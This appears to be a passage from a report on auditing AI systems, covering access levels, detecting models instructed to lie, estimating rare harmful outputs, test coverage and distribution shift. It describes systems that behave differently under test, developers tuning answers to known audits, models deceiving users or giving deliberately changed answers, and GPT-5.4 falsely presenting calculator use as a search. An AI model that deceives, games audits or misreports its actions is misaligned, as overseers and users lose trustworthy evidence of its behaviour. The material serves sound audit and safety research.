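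Hansen and Loftus give good reason to distrust explanations based on outputs. They studied a common kind of chart that shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. Suppose a hiring model's scores rise with age for men and fall with age for women by the same amount. The average line is flat, so age appears not to matter. If the model never receives a person's gender but infers it from other facts, a chart of its inputs will not show gender. This supports what Casper and colleagues say about explanations, but it does little to weaken O'Neil's approach, which would compare how men and women of different ages fared.

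This part of the dispute is about what an audit is for, so no experiment could settle it. If a regulator only has to decide whether a bank's refusals break a discrimination rule, O'Neil's approach is enough. Someone who has been refused a loan may need more, and Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union may have a right to an explanation of an automated decision that harmed them. The cause also matters for predicting what the system will do next. If the bank treats women worse because of a temporary cut-off, the problem may disappear next month, but it probably won't if the weights are responsible.

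Casper and colleagues say that there are so many possible inputs that black-box auditors must rely on rules of thumb to choose which ones to test. O'Neil disputes this because O'Neil's company always studies as many of a system's past decisions as it can obtain. Both are right about the systems they have in mind. A lender's records cover thousands of people much like the next applicant. A chatbot has no such records before its release, and even years later its records don't include attacks that nobody has tried.

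O'Neil's method also requires the bank's files on past applicants, which black-box access to the lending system does not provide. O'Neil gets such data from companies that cooperate, or through regulators who insist on it. The choice between past decisions and invented inputs therefore depends partly on what access the auditor has, and outsiders often can't get the better evidence for O'Neil's purposes without help.

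Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil accepts this, provided that the system passes consistently and the auditor uses a battery of tests. That is reasonable if the company is honest, but Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil's post doesn't address this problem.

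Le Merrer and Tredan consider this the central weakness of the field, since most auditing methods assume the company answers truthfully. They cite a proof that a company can give an auditor a doctored sample of its data that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from a genuine one. Real decisions are therefore better evidence than invented inputs only if the auditor can be sure they are real.

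According to Le Merrer and Tredan, each extra fact about a model lets the auditor work with fewer queries, but it is also one more thing the company could misstate. A method that depends on a model's internals may stop working when the company replaces the model, while a black-box method works on any model. They therefore recommend that auditors assume as little as possible about a system and have legal means of checking whatever they do assume, such as a right to inspect data on the company's servers.

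### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, though it is not always enough. An auditor can learn how a particular system behaves only from the trained model, since the same data or training code could have produced many different models.

They also see practical advantages. The company does not have to reveal its code, data or weights. The auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, which records of past decisions do not allow. The same test can be used on many models, and it still works after a developer changes a model's internal design. A program can also run thousands of cases through an AI system cheaply. To test a company's human recruiters the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all to judge invented applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

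A system can behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Their own list of open problems includes making sure that audit evidence reflects the system in use.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that an auditor also cannot tell from outputs alone what developers intended, which often matters in law, or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and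 Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify the extra weight or drop it.

Even with good access, the verdict can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor sees 40 of the bank's decisions, in which it approved 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The evidence is too weak to overturn a presumption either way, so the bank passes only if the auditor starts by presuming that it is fair. Cen and Alur point out that the choice of presumption also affects how much companies disclose. A bank that is presumed fair gains by handing over as few records as possible, while one that must prove its fairness has a reason to hand over more.

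### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested part of this argument with measurements. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probes' access to the audited model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's final output. Higher levels added the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and then the activations of the model's internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. None of the levels included source code.

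In the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10, depending on the number of queries. These results fit O'Neil's experience. Because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, an auditor who wants to measure it more precisely mainly needs more outputs.

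The second task was to detect dishonest developers. The probe received a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers and the response that the developer reported, and had to classify the response as genuine or false. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

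With outputs alone, the probes stayed at about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a false "approve" looks exactly like a true one. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06, the first internal layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Full access therefore brought average detection to roughly 0.7, which is far from reliable.

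This is the clearest experimental support for the warning that O'Neil left unanswered. Still, the probe had to judge each response on its own, whereas a real auditor might compare a bank's reported decisions with the letters its customers received. Both tasks also used artificial classifiers with only five inputs, so the exact figures are a poor guide to commercial systems, though the reasons behind the results should carry over better.

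### Detecting lies

The third task used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and then judged whether simple factual statements were true. For instance, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish when instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction, and it was trained on labelled examples (transcripts). The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

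| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer improved the probes more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. With one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no layer. The 0.90 score depends on word probabilities, which many black-box auditors do not get. With the text alone, the probes scored 0.86. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so on this task an auditor would gain little by demanding to see the whole model.

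The benefit of full access also depended on the model. In one comparison, probes given only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who based access requirements on Gemma alone would set them too low for Mistral.

All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds. In one, a model claimed not to know the answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral circumstances, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, the probes did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral.

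When the probes had access to internal layers, more training data made their results slightly worse on average. For some kinds of lie, more access also made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. This is plausible because, on Llama, the scores fell least for the self-descriptions, where the model could also have instructions to lie.

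These results, including the 0.67, are lower bounds on what a probe can achieve, because someone with the same access might design a better one. But the score on unfamiliar lies is the more realistic guide for an auditor who wants to know whether a new chatbot deceives people, because the auditor does not have a labelled collection of its lies and cannot assume that they will resemble the ones in a benchmark.

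## How much of a model's behaviour can tests cover?

The standard way to find gaps in the testing of ordinary software is to measure coverage, the share of a program, or of its possible inputs, that the tests exercise.

The weakest measure of test coverage is statement coverage, which counts the statements that run at least once during testing. If a lending program has a line that refuses minors and every test applicant is an adult, that line never runs, and the engineers can see that it wasn't tested. Branch coverage is stricter because the tests must take every decision both ways. Suppose a program deducts points from anyone with more than three late payments. A test applicant with five late payments runs all of that code, which satisfies statement coverage, but branch coverage also requires a test applicant with three or fewer.

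Aviation standards require a still stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. For each condition in a decision, engineers must show that changing that condition alone can change the result. Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant has enough income and also has either low debt or a guarantor. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

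| Enough income | Low debt | Guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |

The first two rows differ only in income, the first and third only in debt, and the last two only in the guarantor. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of the rule's "or", the first test would have failed. Low coverage is a reliable sign that testing is unfinished, but full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, because no test can run a rule that the programmer forgot to write.

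### Coverage in a neural network

Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from these measures, because its code puts every input through the same calculations. In a dense network, which uses all its weights every time, a single input runs every line. For example, the two-weight lending model refuses everyone in one district, but a single test applicant from outside that district runs the whole score calculation. An engineer could then report full statement coverage of the calculation without discovering the −3. Engineers therefore cannot simply apply ordinary coverage methods to neural networks, as *TensorFuzz* (2018) points out.

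Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A network consists of many small computing units called neurons, and they counted a neuron as covered if at least one test pushed its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Even all the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. The DeepXplore program searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree. When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the program can find errors without being given the right answer. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including some that would have made a self-driving car hit a guard rail.

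It was less clear that neuron coverage was responsible for this success. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified existing methods of generating misleading images so that they also raised neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some of the network's possible answers over others. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes that the researchers came to doubt that raising coverage was a meaningful goal. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already found only a weak link between coverage and a network's ability to withstand small changes to its inputs. One likely reason is that a network's answer depends on combinations of neurons. A few tests may activate each of 100 neurons at least once, but those neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns.

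Researchers have since devised finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts tests that push neurons outside that range. A third, adapted from aviation, checks whether changing the sign of one neuron can change the sign of another in the next layer, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). "Surprise adequacy" measures how unlike the training data a test input is. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues presented a tool that calculates six coverage measures and tried it on networks that included one for steering taxiing aircraft.

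These measures can show an auditor what kinds of input the tests lack. But nobody can convert a coverage score into the probability that the next user encounters a failure. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot calculate neuron coverage.

### Ten thousand clean tests

An auditor could instead ignore the network's interior and ask what share of its possible inputs the tests include. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 100-token prompts is

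50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

If a billion computers had each run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ prompts. Most possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts.

Trying each prompt once would not be enough either, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several small models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the first test but 63.9% on the second,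 so the two models differed in safety despite having the same score on the first test.

Since auditors can't test everything, they test a sample and reason from it. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of uses. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty, set that chance to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

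n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For ten thousand tests the limit is 0.0003, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but these tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure.

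Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, met this limit when measuring the effect of safety training. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret strings. The obvious method is unsafe because its running time can leak information about the secret. They then trained a second version of the model to use the safe method. In 2,000 attempts, each version typically made no mistakes. The rule of three puts both failure rates below 0.15%, but this does not show whether the training helped. The training did help, but confirming that by direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts.

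The rule also depends on three conditions that auditors can easily break. The tests must be independent, so ten thousand rewordings of fifty questions provide much less evidence than ten thousand separate questions. The auditor must recognise every failure; if the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Most importantly, the auditor must draw the tests from the same mix of inputs as real use, which is often impossible before release.

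The limit also applies only to the kind of failure the auditor counted. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of queries and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. But the ratios between models changed when the researchers broadened the definition of failure, for example to include gibberish.

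### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight-control programs that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

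One proposed shortcut was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But each bug would cause failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

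Some systems are easier to test because they can process test inputs much faster than real ones arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could reach the same standard after 1.32 years of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A lending system is more like the system with one input a day than like a flight computer, and a bank may also tolerate far more errors. If one wrong refusal in a thousand is acceptable, about 3,000 tests without an error are enough, provided someone can tell which refusals are wrong.

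Aviation standards for flight software rely on evidence about how engineers designed, reviewed and tested the code, including condition coverage, rather than on a measured failure rate. Auditors of neural networks also can't run enough tests to measure very low failure rates, and they lack a coverage measure they can trust.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to travel 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

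That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers must observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than for human drivers. Test-driving can therefore settle questions about common harms, but cars can realistically drive far enough to settle questions about deaths only after release. Waymo, the successor to Google's driverless-car project, has since covered hundreds of millions of miles, but it did so while already carrying passengers.

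### Small groups

An overall failure rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups of people. Suppose an auditor wants to measure the gap between two groups' approval rates to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If there are n people in each group, the margin of error is largest when both approval rates are 50%:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

If the margin is 0.02, n is about 4,800. (With approval rates near 90%, about 1,700 would do.)

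That is manageable for men and women, but discrimination may affect a combination of attributes, such as young women with foreign qualifications. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, and at 4,800 cases each the auditor would need 4.9 million. The invented software company has records of 400,000 loans, or about 390 per group if they are evenly spread. The margin of error is then about 7 percentage points, and in practice some groups would have hardly any members. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tested each of the 1,024 groups at the usual 5% level and the system treated them all equally, about 50 would still appear to get unequal treatment by chance.

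Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing beforehand which groups matter most, or by using paired tests, which have less random variation because both applications in most pairs get the same answer. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only about 6% of the pairs. At that rate, about 550 pairs would have been enough to measure the gap to within 2 percentage points. Auditors can also write as many applications as they need for a rare group, though invented applicants may not resemble real ones.

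### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

The rule of three applies to random testing. An auditor who searches for failures, by red-teaming or with a program like DeepXplore, may find failures in an afternoon that random tests would miss for years.

But searching for failures doesn't show how often they will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures so rare that no user would meet them, and can miss common ones if the auditor looks in the wrong place or stops too early. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't use the 3/n limit on the failure rate, because the tests were not a random sample.

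Auditors can also test relations between outputs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. The auditor does not need to know the right answer to a question, only how the answers to two related questions should compare. For example, raising an applicant's income while changing nothing else should not lower the chance of approval, and rewording a question should not change a chatbot's willingness to answer it. Paired tests for discrimination are another example.

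Testing a language model on one wording of a request is a poor guide to how it will respond to the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues used the chatbot Grok-3 to write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, then estimated how often several models would answer them. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion for "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?" and 1.5 in a thousand for "What are ways to belittle someone based on their gender?" The second question was the worst of 25 rewordings, and the first figure is too small to check by direct counting, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

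Relation tests don't need known correct answers, so an auditor can generate them in huge numbers. But they can miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a lending model that refuses everyone in a district, whatever their income, still passes a test that checks whether earning more lowers an applicant's chances.

### Forecasting rare failures

A third group of researchers tries to estimate the rate of failures too rare to count directly. Measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers by counting may take around a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Yet even a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times a day in a popular chatbot.

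Jones and colleagues begin with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A single reply gives only a yes or a no. The probability is more informative, because a query that has never yet drawn a harmful reply may have a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. They take the ten highest probabilities in a test set and convert each probability p to a score:

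ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending that line gives a forecast of the worst query's score in a much larger set.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but requires access to output probabilities and ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. The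 researchers also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries. They never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so extending the forecasts to billions of queries is plausible but untested.

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single question by altering the model's internal activations to create a less safe version. This version fails often, and they correct for that by giving each harmful reply a weight:

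weight = (probability of the reply in the original model) / (its probability in the unsafe version)

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful replies by sampling from an unsafe version of it, then adjusting for how much less likely the original is to give those replies. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 2% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's estimated rate is 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But an auditor needs the model's weights to build the unsafe version.

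To estimate how often a model fails, Reichherzer and colleagues compare its token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse and amplify the difference until failures are common enough to count. They use that count to estimate the failure rate in the real model. They checked 41 estimates, each based on about 1,000 labelled samples, against direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three, and the worst two were about eight times too low and five times too high. A version of importance sampling was slightly more accurate on the simplest tasks, but it needed three to four times as many labelled samples, and on some harder tasks it was off by more than a factor of ten. All these results come from one small model writing short pieces of code. The method also requires full token probabilities from both versions of the model,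 which developers of closed models rarely give outside auditors.

The methods become less dependable for still rarer events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A method based on the models' activations avoided this but tended to overestimate. They suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer the overestimate, while one who must avoid false alarms should choose a less biased method.

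*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model does something rare, using only black-box access. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce answers of over 1,000 tokens, a tenth of those produce over 2,000 and a tenth of those over 4,000, the chance of the longest answers is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. At each stage, the method searches for new prompts close to the ones that reached that stage. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. However, a program assembles the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not show how often real users would see the behaviour.

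OpenAI has come closest to forecasting behaviour in real use, because it has records of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model, then compared it with the model's actual behaviour after release.

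Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour to which both methods apply. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, though they did better where behaviour had changed.

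Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

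Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations took place before many people used chatbots to operate other software, and Williams and colleagues did not test whether public records could predict failures in that kind of work.

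## Why do systems fail in conditions the audit did not include?

A test result describes how a system handles the inputs the auditor used. If people later use the system on different inputs, its error rate can change even though nobody has altered it. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between test conditions and conditions of use.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes. Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter on its customers' mail, and then a florist signs up. The florist gets orders and supplier invoices that few other customers receive, but everyone still agrees on which messages are spam.

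The frequency of outcomes can also change. Flu causes the same symptoms in January as in July, but more people have it in January. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have both a fever and a cough, and so do 10% of people without it. If 2% of a clinic's patients have flu in July, about 14% of those with both symptoms have it. If 20% have flu in January, the figure rises to about 67%. A program that learned from July's patients would badly underestimate the risk in January.

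The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. One person wants a shop's weekly newsletter and another marks it as spam, so a filter that uses only the message can't classify it correctly for both.

A recession could bring all these changes to the bank at once. More applicants would have irregular incomes, more borrowers would default, and a given income and debt would no longer carry the same risk.

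Even a change in the mix alone can make an audit result badly out of date. Suppose the lending model is wrong about 2% of common cases, such as people with salaries, and 20% of rare ones, such as people paid from abroad. If 90% of the auditor's test cases are common, the audit finds

error = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Then the bank opens branches near a border, and half of its applicants are paid from abroad:

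error = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The error rate has almost tripled even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor who reports separate error rates for common and rare cases, instead of the average, lets the bank work out the error for any mix of the two. With error rates of 2% on common cases and 20% on rare ones, the overall error is 2% + 18% × r, where r is the share of rare cases. A bank that tolerates 5% errors can therefore rely on the audit until rare cases exceed one in six. But the auditor has to guess in advance which cases to separate, and a recession could change both rates.

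### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model that makes yes-or-no decisions can do in a new setting:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The auditor measures the error in the old setting. The distance d measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, without using the outcomes. Any two decision rules that this type of model could represent will disagree with each other at some rate in each setting, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can produce. For example, two lending rules that differ only on people paid from abroad disagree about 10% of the old applicants and 50% of the new ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. The last term, λ, is the error in the old setting plus the error in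 the new one, for whichever single rule makes that sum smallest.

The proof compares the model with the best single rule, h*. In the new setting, the model can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The model's error in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the two settings.

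For the bank with the border branches, the theorem's upper limit on the error is 3.8% + 40% + λ, or at least 43.8%. The true error is 11%, so the theorem is correct, but its limit is too high to serve as a forecast.

The distance is still useful for comparing settings, and an auditor can estimate it without knowing any outcomes, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does little better than guess, the inputs are similar, at least in ways that this type of classifier can detect. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews, training programs to recognise favourable reviews of one type of product, such as books or kitchenware, and testing them on reviews of clothing. Programs trained on more distant products made more errors. For books and DVDs, however, the distance alone was well above one half, so the limit on the error was higher than the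 error rate of guessing.

An auditor can't calculate λ without labelled data from the new setting, which for a lender means records of who repaid. With enough of those records, the auditor could measure the model's error directly and wouldn't need the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore λ in their experiment because reviewers praise every product in much the same words, so one rule works well for all of them.

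Lenders have no such assurance. Suppose that in a recession the applications look the same as before, so d is zero, but 15% of all applicants switch from repaying to defaulting. Any rule based only on the applications is wrong about those people either before the recession or during it, so λ is at least 15%. The limit on the error rises from 3.8% to at least 18.8%, yet an auditor who compared old and new applications would see no difference.

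### Same code, same data, different models

Distribution shift is harder to plan for because two models that perform equally well in the old setting may perform very differently in the new one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with near-equal scores on familiar data. Such a procedure does not favour the models that would also work elsewhere.

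A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. In the early days, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only the difference between the two terms. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and less than 5% with the second. The pair the software selects can depend on the value from which it starts searching.

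A neural network has millions of weights, the values that training adjusts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same code and pictures, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so an auditor would have considered them interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores were a poor guide to which classifiers would do best on the pixelated pictures.

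The seed mattered less under some other conditions. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread was only about twice that on the standard test. But even on the standard test, any two of the classifiers labeled about 16% of the pictures differently, despite having almost the same score.

The same problem appeared in a system for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on pictures from the four familiar types. Two versions whose risk estimates were about equally reliable on the familiar types differed markedly on the new one. A clinic that bought a different camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on which version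 it had.

Biases can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. An audit for discrimination that covered only one version would not have been valid for the rest.

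Even an auditor who had read all the code and training data could not have told these models apart, which is a further reason why source code does not determine behaviour. Short, readable models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a simple weighted-sum model that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes. Each version used different genetic variants from groups that people tend to inherit together. How well a version worked for British people was only weakly related to how well it worked for others.

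They advise testing the trained model itself under the conditions in which people will use it. An auditor can score subgroups separately, collect a test set with a different camera, or run paired tests. These stress tests would have exposed most of the differences described here, but each covers only a condition that somebody thought to test.

Similar problems have appeared in work on newer language models. OpenAI's largest error in forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product. Realistic prompts were not enough, because the model's surroundings are also part of its input. The lie detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. If an auditor relies on a learned detector, both the detector and the audited model may fail under new conditions.

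### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was fairly simple, but Epic kept it proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a test of it.

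In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

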